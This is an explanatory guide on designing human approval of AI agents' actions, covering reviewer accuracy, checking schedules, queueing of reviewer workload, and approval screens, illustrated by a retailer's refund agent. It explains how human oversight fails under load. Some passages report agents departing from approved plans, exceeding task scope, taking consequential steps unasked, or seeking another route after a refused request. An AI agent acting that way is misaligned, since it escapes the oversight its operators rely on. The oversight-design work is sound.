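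In a study of 80 volunteers, people who saw a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log approved 32.5%, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. Half of the requests were unsafe, so reviewers who rarely see a bad one might do worse. At 39 seconds per step, reviewing a 50-step task would take over half an hour, and Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session.

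Someone who reviews the finished work can inspect all of it, but many faults leave no visible sign. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks and missed it in 43, although they knew that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

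An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to expect one such failure to keep a reviewer alert for the rest of the day.

Checking at selected points saves the reviewer's attention for the steps that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan, then requesting confirmation before any action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin stops twice for approval, first of its plan and then of the finished code. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*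 and found similar combinations. Developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed its work afterwards.

Plan approval seems to prevent some problems later in the task. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. The retailer should therefore approve the plan for the coat refunds and keep the gates on the payment run and the email. Those two requests are class D anyway, so approving the plan adds only one more request.

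### Why users reject more plans than permission requests

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan usually arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas permission requests repeatedly interrupt the work.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to 3% of single permission requests and 3% of the parts of a plan, and rejects the whole plan if she objects to any part. She would then reject 39% of plans with 16 parts (1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39), while giving each part no more attention than a single request. Real objections aren't independent and many plans are shorter, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

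Approving a plan also involves a different judgment from approving a command. A user can reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work another way, and little work is lost because the agent hasn't started. With a permission request, she decides whether one command may run, usually as part of an approach she has already accepted. This difference fits the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in which misunderstandings led developers to step in more often than risky commands did. Users may also ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult, which would make bad plans more common.

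The percentages aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is right. An experiment could test them by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single request for others, then comparing how many in each group stop it. For now, the 39% shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but not that they catch dangerous steps. The participants who trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones suggest some caution about assuming that they do.

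### A model of when to check

When the agent's mistakes can be put right, a late check mostly wastes time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and noticed that they usually dealt with errors in the same four stages:

- Confirm: the user checks whether the current result is right.
- Diagnose: if it is wrong, she goes back to the last step she has verified and inspects each later step until she finds the first error.
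- Correct: she tells the agent what to change.
- Redo: the agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Checking more often takes more time but leaves less work to diagnose and redo when a step goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues built a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. They assume that an error in one step makes every later result wrong, and that checks are always accurate.

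Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will check again after step j. She always spends time on that check. If all the steps in between succeeded, only the time for the rest of the task remains. If one of them failed, she also needs time to diagnose and correct it, the agent needs time to redo the work, and the task continues from the step before the error. The model weights each of these outcomes by its probability and adds them up. In simplified notation:

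T(i, j) = c(j) + S(i, j) × V(j) + Σ E(i, m) × [D(i, m) + k(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | The last step the user has verified (0 at the start) |
| j | The step after which she checks next |
| m | The first step that goes wrong |
| T(i, j) | Expected time from step i to the end of the task if the next check follows step j |
| c(j) | Time to confirm the result after step j |
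| S(i, j) | Chance that every step from i + 1 to j succeeds |
| V(j) | Lowest expected time from step j to the end, with the best choice of later checks (0 after the last step) |
| Σ | Sum over every possible first error, from m = i + 1 to m = j |
| E(i, m) | Chance that the steps before m succeed and step m fails |
| D(i, m) | Time to diagnose, by inspecting steps i + 1 to m |
| k(m) | Time to correct the instructions for step m |
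| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(m − 1) | Lowest expected time from the step before the error |

The equation leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time on any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time k(m) when they compute schedules, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

The formula is recursive because the time from step i depends on the best times from later steps, so the model works backwards from the end. From the second-to-last step, the only possible check is the final one, so the expected time is easy to calculate. From the step before that, the user can check after one step or after two. The model calculates the expected time for both, keeps the lower time as V and records which check produced it. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start. Following the recorded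 choices forwards then gives the best schedule. A task with 16 steps and a compulsory final check has 32,768 possible schedules, but this method needs to compare only 136 pairs of i and j.

### A task with two steps

Suppose each confirmation, inspection of a step and repeated step takes 1 unit of time, correction time is left out, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. The calculation works backwards, starting after step one, when only step two and the final confirmation remain. The confirmation takes 1 unit. There is a 20% chance that step two is wrong, in which case the user spends 1 unit inspecting it and 1 unit repeating it, then returns to the final confirmation with the same chance of error.

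V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75

If she checks only at the end, there is a 20% chance that step one was wrong. In that case she inspects one step, the agent redoes both, and she faces the same situation again. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that step one was right and step two wrong. Then she inspects both steps, the agent redoes the second, and 1.75 units remain on average.

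End only = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + End only) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so End only = 2.36 ÷ 0.8 = 2.95

If she also checks after step one, that check takes 1 unit. She then has an 80% chance of going on to step two and a 20% chance of having to diagnose the problem, redo step one and check it again.

Step one too = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + Step one too), so Step one too = 2.8 ÷ 0.8 = 3.50

The extra check isn't worth its cost at 80%. With a less reliable agent that succeeds at each step only half the time, the same calculation gives:

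V(1) = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4

End only = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + End only) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 4), so End only = 4.25 ÷ 0.5 = 8.50

Step one too = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + Step one too), so Step one too = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8.00

Now the early check saves half a unit, because it often keeps the agent from having to redo a second step that was built on a wrong first one. The two schedules are equally good when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. These figures assume that the user keeps to her schedule after an error. In the full model, she could switch to the better one, which lowers 3.50 to 3.39 and 8.50 to 8.25 but doesn't change which schedule is better overall.

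Longer tasks need intermediate checks even when their steps are much more reliable than those of shorter tasks, because an error can affect more later steps. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. When each step succeeded 99% of the time, the best schedule had only the final check.

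### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, and each person did every kind of task under both schedules. Average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds with the single check to 228.9 seconds with the model's schedule (13.54%). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred the single check and 2 had no preference.

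Intermediate checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early in the task and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle. They increased completion time by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The agents were simulated, with running times and errors fixed in advance. This made the comparison fair, since both schedules faced an error in the same place, but it probably exaggerated the saving because every paired trial contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would finish without one, and intermediate checks would only slow those down.

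On average, the agent's work took 78% of the completion time, and the reviewer's confirmation and diagnosis took the other 22%. Much of the saving therefore came from less waiting. A developer who needs the result will value that, but an employee who reviews other requests while the agent works gains less and may lose time to the extra interruptions.

The participants compared intermediate checks only with a single check at the end, so their preference doesn't show that the model's schedule beats a simple rule, such as one check halfway. In a computer simulation, Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedule with randomly placed checks. It matched or slightly beat random checks at their best frequency in all three kinds of task. Most of the benefit may therefore come from checking about the right number of times, which a company could estimate without the model.

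The assumption that every check gives the right answer is harder to accept, because participants in the researchers' first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. If a reviewer approves a wrong result after step four, the model treats steps one to four as correct, and any later diagnosis starts at step five. The retailer should therefore let reviewers reopen steps they have approved.

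### Steps that nobody can redo

The model treats a wrong step as lost time, but if the agent pays £1,680 to the wrong cards, redoing the step costs another £1,680 and doesn't recover the first payment. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible risks and compulsory checks on high-stakes actions to future work.

Giving the payment a very large redo penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because the model only allows checks after a step has run. Suppose redoing step one in the two-step task added 1,000 units. At 80% success, the agent redoes step one 0.25 times on average under either schedule, so both totals would rise by 250 units and checking only at the end would still look better.

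An irreversible step therefore needs a gate immediately before it, even if the schedule doesn't place one there. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after such an action as notification rather than control. Approval of the plan can't serve as this gate either, because the reviewer read the plan before the agent had worked out the cards and amounts.

The model is still useful for the work between gates. The agent can easily repeat its search for the coat orders and its calculations, so the retailer can schedule checks on them to save time. The gate before the payment run is the final check on this work, and it may be the only one needed if the search and calculations are reliable.

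### When to ask again

Approving a plan doesn't authorise later departures from it, just as approving a £140 refund doesn't authorise one of £240, because nobody has decided whether the change is acceptable. Users complain about such departures fairly often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. In another 7.5% it went beyond the scope of the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These are shares of what people chose to post about, so they don't show how often agents do these things.

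To enforce the limits of an approval, the retailer's software needs a record of the approved plan to compare each action with. If the plan is in ordinary prose, a model has to judge whether a step departs from it. It is safer to store the plan with exact limits, which in this case are 12 named orders, £140 for each, £1,680 in total, and payment only to the original cards.

| What changes | Ask again if | Example |
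|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent adds, drops or replaces a step that affects anyone or anything outside its own drafts | It wants to send vouchers instead of refunds |
| Recipient | Money, a message or data would go to anyone or anywhere not on the approved list | One customer's card has expired, and the agent proposes another card |
| Amount | A payment or the total leaves the approved range, in either direction | The agent deducts £20 from a refund for wear |
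| Scope | The action would reach more people, records or systems, or need wider permissions | The agent finds a second faulty batch with 30 more buyers |

The new request should cover only what has changed. If one customer's card has expired, the other 11 refunds can go ahead while the reviewer looks at hers. The agent shouldn't ask about changes that make no difference, such as looking up the orders in a different sequence. Unnecessary requests use up attention the reviewer needs for changes that matter. They made up 1.2% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found.

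Some actions break the user's instructions even though the recipient, amount and tool are all allowed. In the auditor example, only the contents of the file broke the instructions. Hossain and colleagues built software that records which data went into each file, compares a proposed action with the user's original restriction, and ties any approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. It blocks the action if it finds a violation or if its records are incomplete. In a test with one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe effects that actually happened from 43.3% to 5.0%.

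The facts can also change while the agent's request stays the same. If a shop assistant refunds one of the 12 customers by hand after the reviewer approves the payment run, the agent's request would pay her twice. The software should look up each order again just before paying, and approvals should expire, perhaps at the end of the day. The software must also repeat this check before any retry, because a refund may have gone through even if the payment system timed out.

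## Matching requests to reviewers' time

The retailer's controls leave its reviewer with 34 reviews on an ordinary day. Whether she can do them carefully depends on how long each takes and how much of her day she can give to them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, mention oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a way multi-agent systems can fail. A single busy agent can also send requests faster than one reviewer can handle them.

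### Checking whether the work fits

The retailer can check this before the agent goes live:

1. Measure how long a careful decision takes in each consequence class.
2. Multiply each time by the number of requests in that class and add up the results.
3. Compare the total with the reviewer's protected time, in which she has no other duties.
4. Repeat the comparison for the busiest day and the busiest hour.
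5. If the work doesn't fit, change the gate.

The log of an existing gate is a poor source of review times for the first step because some reviewers were hurrying. The retailer could instead take 30 past requests from each class, including some it knows were wrong, and ask experienced employees to decide them with all the evidence and no queue. If they miss many of the wrong ones, they took too little time or the evidence was inadequate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with full details took a median of 39 seconds and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, so planning on that time would be risky.

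Review time should include everything the reviewer does before being ready for the next request, such as looking up the order and writing down a reason. The total should be calculated from the mean review time, because the median doesn't reflect how long the slow cases take. If nine refunds take 1 minute each and the tenth takes 11 minutes, the median is 1 minute but the mean is 2, so a plan based on the median would allow half the time needed.

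Suppose the retailer measures review times of 2 minutes for a class C request or a class B sample and 6 minutes for a class D request.

| Work | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C requests passed on by the automated check | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Class D requests | 18 | 6 | 108 |
| Class B samples | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | | 140 |

The supervisor who had half an hour between other duties could complete about a fifth of the 140 minutes of review. Without the automated check, the 98 requests in classes C and D would take 268 minutes. If a reviewer had to approve all 1,000 of the agent's actions in 140 minutes, each would get 8.4 seconds, which is time for little more than a click.

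### Why a reviewer needs spare time

Utilisation is the reviewing time that requests need, divided by the reviewing time available. If the retailer sets aside 150 minutes a day, utilisation is 140 ÷ 150, or 93%. That looks efficient, but requests arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with only 10 spare minutes recovers slowly from a busy spell. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a request waits before anyone starts on it:

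mean wait = m × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here m is the mean review time and u is utilisation. The retailer's mean is 140 ÷ 34, or about 4.1 minutes.

| Reviewing time available | Utilisation | Long-run mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 150 minutes | 93% | 58 minutes |
| 175 minutes | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 200 minutes | 70% | 10 minutes |

At the earlier rate of 50p a minute, increasing reviewer time from 150 to 200 minutes a day costs £25 a day and cuts the average wait by about 48 minutes. The wait is much longer at 150 minutes because the spare share of time, 1 − u, clears any backlog, and it is under 7%, compared with 30% at 200 minutes. If requests increased by just over 7%, they would fill the 150 minutes and the queue would keep growing.

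The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took either 2 or 6 minutes, a more general version of the formula would give waits of about 36 minutes at 93% and 6 minutes at 70%.

The figures are long-run averages, which a short shift may never reach. By a standard approximation, a queue at 93% utilisation takes about 60 hours of reviewing to approach its long-run average, compared with two and a half hours at 70%. If the reviewer starts each 150-minute shift with an empty queue, the average wait will be well under 58 minutes. But if she carries unfinished requests over to the next day, the average will move towards that figure.

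The formula also counts only waiting during reviewing hours. If the reviewer works from 2 p.m. to 4:30 p.m., a customer whose refund request arrives at 9 a.m. waits at least five hours, whatever the utilisation.

Averages also hide busy days. Suppose class D requests average 18 a day and arrive independently. About one day in three will bring 20 or more, raising the total to at least 152 minutes. With 200 minutes available, class D requests would push the total over the limit on only about one day in 100. Real requests often share a cause, which makes the peaks worse. If a pricing error produces 12 large refunds in an hour, those alone need 72 minutes of review.

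Changing the order of work can shorten waits without adding reviewer time. Nobody is waiting for the 4 class B samples, so the reviewer can leave them until the rest of the queue is empty. The other 30 requests take 132 minutes to review, and their average wait in a 150-minute day falls from 58 minutes to about 32.

### Decisions that took seconds

In the formula, review time doesn't depend on the length of the queue. But real reviewers can shorten the queue by deciding faster, and then no backlog appears in the log.

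*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software found claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took 10 seconds.

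Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for certain routine screenings and didn't prevent patients from receiving care, because it only affected whether the insurer paid.

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At two minutes each, an invented figure, it would take 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Anyone comparing those figures could have seen that the system left no time for individual judgment. If, as Cigna could argue, a simple mismatch of codes doesn't need individual judgment, then the rule decides the claim and the doctor's signature adds nothing. In that case, the company should describe the process as automated review and measure how often the rule is wrong.

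+972 Magazine's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024) quotes anonymous Israeli intelligence officers on a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was male, although the officers understood that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that account is accurate, the check could not have caught a man wrongly marked as a militant.

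The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published accounts. A record of what evidence each analyst opened, and for how long, would help.

A very short review time can show that the reviewer didn't weigh the evidence, unless they had studied it earlier. A long review time is much weaker evidence that they did weigh it, because they may have opened the request and then answered the phone.

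### Code review when AI raises the volume

The evidence for these two cases comes partly from leaked documents or anonymous witnesses, whereas code review leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product.

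The company reached the goal in April 2026, when engineers were merging 2.31 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
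| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the study period. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so the average per reviewer stayed nearly the same. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled, and pull requests with no human review rose from 11 of the original 100 to about 99 of the 310.

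This is roughly what would happen if each person could do only a certain amount of careful reviewing. But comments are an imperfect measure of care, because a reviewer can read closely and approve without commenting. The share of the company's pull requests that reverse earlier changes also didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Reviewers may have dropped the reviews that mattered least, or automated review may have made up for the dropped reviews. He and colleagues point out that both measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

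The retailer can tolerate less of this kind of drift because it can't take back an email sent to the whole mailing list, while a developer can usually reverse a bad code change.

Counting requests would also have understated the extra work, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Twice as many pull requests per reviewer therefore probably meant more than twice as much to read. The retailer should repeat its time measurements whenever the agent starts proposing larger or more complicated actions.

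### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If attention falls as the number of requests rises, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. A model scores 125 proposed actions for risk, and the software sends every action above a chosen score to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come before:

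r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer stops every dangerous action up to review C. Each review after that lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at review 35 and 20% from review 65 onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the software never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of actions for review, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the software sent every action.

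No person took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from that assumption. The curve starts with a perfect reviewer and allows no recovery after a break. That starting point is much too optimistic, because Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their later fall to 5% is consistent with the decline Turan assumes.

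The labels are uncertain too. Turan labelled the 125 actions and counted 83 as dangerous, but 52 of those merely needed approval, and a careful reviewer might rightly allow many of them. A language model also labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three personas agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The kappa doesn't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

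The retailer can use the idea that a harmless request takes up attention, as well as time, that a later request may need. Under Turan's assumptions with a capacity of 25, a reviewer with 98 requests would stop about 56% of the bad ones on average, and one with 34 would stop about 97%. These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed attention curve. Someone would have to measure real reviewers to find out where attention starts to fall and how quickly.

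### What alarm limits can offer

Industrial control rooms have explicit limits on one person's workload. An alarm there signals that something in the plant needs an operator's action. Two widely used documents set targets. ISA-18.2 is an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of a chemical engineers' institution, combines the standard's targets with those from the guide's third edition.

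| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Many more at high priority |

The average comes from an estimate of how long an alarm takes to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes similar reasoning from ISA-18.2. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run, but adds that validating the published targets will take more research on human performance.

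Industrial plants usually set an alarm's priority by how bad the consequence would be if nobody acted and how long the operator has to prevent it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales shows what can happen when operators receive far more alarms than they can handle. On 24 July, an electrical storm disturbed several units, and operators then faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms for five hours. Meanwhile, the plant kept pumping flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked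 out and exploded.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The other causes it gives are poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed properly, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The method behind the alarm limits applies to approval requests better than the numbers do. The retailer's reviewer handles 34 reviews in 150 minutes, or about 2.3 every 10 minutes, which would count as poor in a control room. But she is finished with a request once she decides, whereas an operator has to watch the plant recover. Her own average of 4.1 minutes per review is a better basis for a limit, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to recalibrate its figures.

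Approval requests should also be prioritized differently from alarms. If an operator ignores an alarm, the plant may get worse, so the most dangerous alarms should come first. When a request is held, the agent doesn't take the action until a reviewer approves it. A wrong export of customer records would be very serious, but a correct one can usually wait until tomorrow, while a customer may need a reply today. The retailer should therefore order its queue by how much harm a delay would cause, and use the consequence class to decide how thorough the review must be.

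In control rooms, an alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when it drops below 5. The gap between these thresholds keeps the system from switching back and forth. The retailer could likewise have its software stop the agent from starting new tasks when the queue holds more than 60 minutes of work, and let it start again when the queue falls to 20 minutes. Milford Haven is a reason to automate this, because people under pressure may try to keep things running.

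### Making the work fit

The table below shows how different changes would affect the retailer's 150-minute day, in which the average wait is 58 minutes. The waits come from the same queueing formula, or from its version for two reviewers who share a queue.

| Change | Effect on the reviewer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Smaller peaks, but the same 140 minutes of work | Customers wait before the request instead of after it |
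| Take away the account-deletion tool | 4 fewer class D requests; average wait about 13 minutes | Staff carry out 4 deletions a day themselves |
| Review 6 similar refunds as one batch | 7.5 minutes saved; average wait about 35 minutes | The first refund waits for the others, and one careless click approves all 6 |
| Add a second reviewer for the same 150 minutes | Average wait about 1 minute | £75 a day, plus training |
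| Let the automated check's doubtful class C actions go ahead | 12 fewer requests; average wait about 18 minutes | £18 a day in extra losses, against £12 saved in reviewing time |

Because the queue is nearly full, removing four requests shortens the average wait by about 45 minutes. That makes narrower permissions attractive, as long as they don't create other work for the same reviewer, such as carrying out the deletions herself.

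Slowing the agent helps with peaks in requests that have no deadline. For example, the agent could spread its bulk emails over the week. Slowing it can't help if the daily average is too high, because a backlog of work then builds up waiting for the agent. Even so, a reviewer who doesn't see 40 requests on her screen may feel less pressure to hurry, and the manager has to deal with the delay instead.

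The saving from the batch is based on the assumption that the first refund takes 2 minutes and each of the others 30 seconds, because the reviewer has to learn about the faulty coats only once. Batching works if the requests share a reason, an amount and a type of evidence. The reviewer must be able to take out one refund and approve the rest, and the batch needs limits on its size and total value. Six refunds of £140 come to £840, so the retailer might reasonably treat the batch as a class D action and give it 6 minutes, which is still half the time six separate reviews take. Cigna's batches of 50 show how far the time per case can fall when there is no minimum.

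Adding reviewers is the simplest answer for work that needs a person, but it is expensive. The Business Times opinion article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. Its author works for a database company that benefits when firms use more AI, and a single bank may not be typical. Costs that high might lead managers to cut reviewing time first when they want to save money.

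Using the earlier figures, moving the doubtful class C actions to another control costs the retailer £6 a day. The check could instead refuse all 12, but nearly 12 customers a day would then lose something they were probably entitled to. Either option is defensible if the reviewer would otherwise rush through class D. If halving her attention lowered her detection rate for class D from 50% to 40%, the retailer would lose an extra £90 a day (18 × 1% × £5,000 × 10%), far more than the £6.

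### When nobody answers in time

A request may expire because the reviewer is ill, the queue is long or a notification never arrived. The software then has to hold the action, refuse it or let it go ahead. If it lets the action go ahead, the gate has only delayed it. This happens most often when reviewers are overloaded, which is also when mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed.

The queueing formula has a companion that gives the share of requests that wait longer than a time t:

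share waiting longer than t = u × e^(−(1 − u) × t ÷ m)

In the long run, about 35% of the retailer's requests would wait more than an hour at 93% utilisation, compared with about 1% at 70%. If the software automatically approved any request that had waited an hour, somewhat fewer than 35% would go through unread, because each request that expires shortens the queue for the others. That would still be a serious failure in a gate meant for irreversible actions, and the approval log might not show it unless the software recorded time-outs separately.

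If no reviewer responds in time, the software should hold a request that will still make sense later, such as a refund. It should tell the customer about the delay, pass the request to a backup reviewer, and check the facts again before paying. It should refuse a request that will go out of date, such as an email about a sale that ends tonight, and tell the agent that the request timed out. Otherwise the agent may treat the refusal as a judgment on the action and look for another way to do the same thing.

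Sometimes waiting for approval does harm. Suppose the agent finds signs that a thief has taken over a customer's account and proposes to freeze it. In an hour the thief could place several orders, while a mistaken freeze would inconvenience the customer only until someone lifts it. The retailer can write a standing rule that lets the agent freeze the account temporarily at once, provided a person reviews the freeze within the hour. The rule should cover only this reversible step, so closing the account still needs prior approval.

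Urgent actions that nobody can undo are harder to handle. If the retailer learns that a button on a child's coat is a choking hazard, it needs to warn the 400 buyers quickly, but a mistaken warning would alarm them needlessly. The retailer could agree on the wording in advance, call an on-duty manager immediately, and allow the software to send only that text if neither the manager nor a backup answers within 15 minutes. People have to settle such exceptions before an emergency. The agent shouldn't be able to mark its own requests as urgent, because it could then skip the queue whenever it misjudged a situation.

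### Sessions, interruptions and cover

The retailer's 140 minutes don't include interruptions. If the reviewer has to answer a question during each of the 34 reviews and needs 30 seconds to find her place again, that adds 17 minutes. The total is then 157 minutes, more than the 150 available, without counting the time spent on the questions. During protected time, someone else therefore has to answer the phone, and new requests shouldn't pop up over the one she is reading unless they can't wait.

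None of the evidence here establishes how long a reviewing session can safely last. Turan's capacities are assumptions, and the alarm targets don't come from studies of people checking an agent's actions. The fall in detection among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts is a reason for caution, but it may partly be due to differences between the testers who reached that point and those who didn't. The retailer could sensibly start with three 50-minute sessions of about 11 reviews each, then lengthen or shorten them according to how many bad requests the reviewer catches early and late in a session.

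Shorter sessions make some requests wait longer. With sessions at 10 a.m., 1 p.m. and 4 p.m., a request that arrives at 10:55 waits more than two hours. That is acceptable for most refunds and for exports, but an account freeze or a safety warning needs someone on call between sessions. The retailer also has to account for the interruptions to that person's other work.

If the retailer's only reviewer is ill for a day, she returns to 30 held actions, which add 132 minutes of work to that day's usual 140. If she has 150 minutes a day for reviews, only 10 are spare, and she would need about 13 working days to catch up. With 200 minutes a day, she would need a little over two. A backup reviewer would prevent most of this delay, provided they already had the training, access to records and authority to refuse actions.

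A backup reviewer who only steps in during emergencies will be slow, so the retailer could give that person one ordinary session a week. The backup should not be a manager whose sales targets suffer when requests wait. The software should send each request to one person at a time, so that neither reviewer leaves it to the other.

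## What to show the reviewer and which answers to offer

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad action if the screen leaves out the fact that would have stopped her. The safest way to design an approval request is to work out what the reviewer has to decide, then how the action could be wrong, and then which fact would reveal each mistake.

For a large refund, the reviewer decides whether to pay this amount to this card now. The amount could be too high, the card could belong to someone else, the retailer could have already paid, or the customer could have asked for something different. Facts from the order system, the payment system and the customer's message can answer most of these questions, so the request needs to include them. It doesn't need the customer's purchase history, because the agent can get a loyal customer's refund wrong as easily as a new one's.

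### Two requests for the same refund

Suppose a small cleaning firm bought ten coats for its staff at £140 each. The owner writes that one has a torn sleeve, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. The agent misreads her message and proposes to refund the whole order, which comes to £1,400. A poor request might read:

> process_refund, order 48213, amount 1400.00. The customer reports that the order arrived damaged and requested a refund. The order is within the 30-day returns period and qualifies under the returns policy. The customer has a good purchase history. Recommended action: approve.

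Under this text are two buttons, "approve" and "deny". A better request for the same refund has seven parts.

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay £1,400 to the card used for the order. This refunds all ten coats. |
| Who and what it affects | One business customer. The retailer has made no earlier refunds on this order. |
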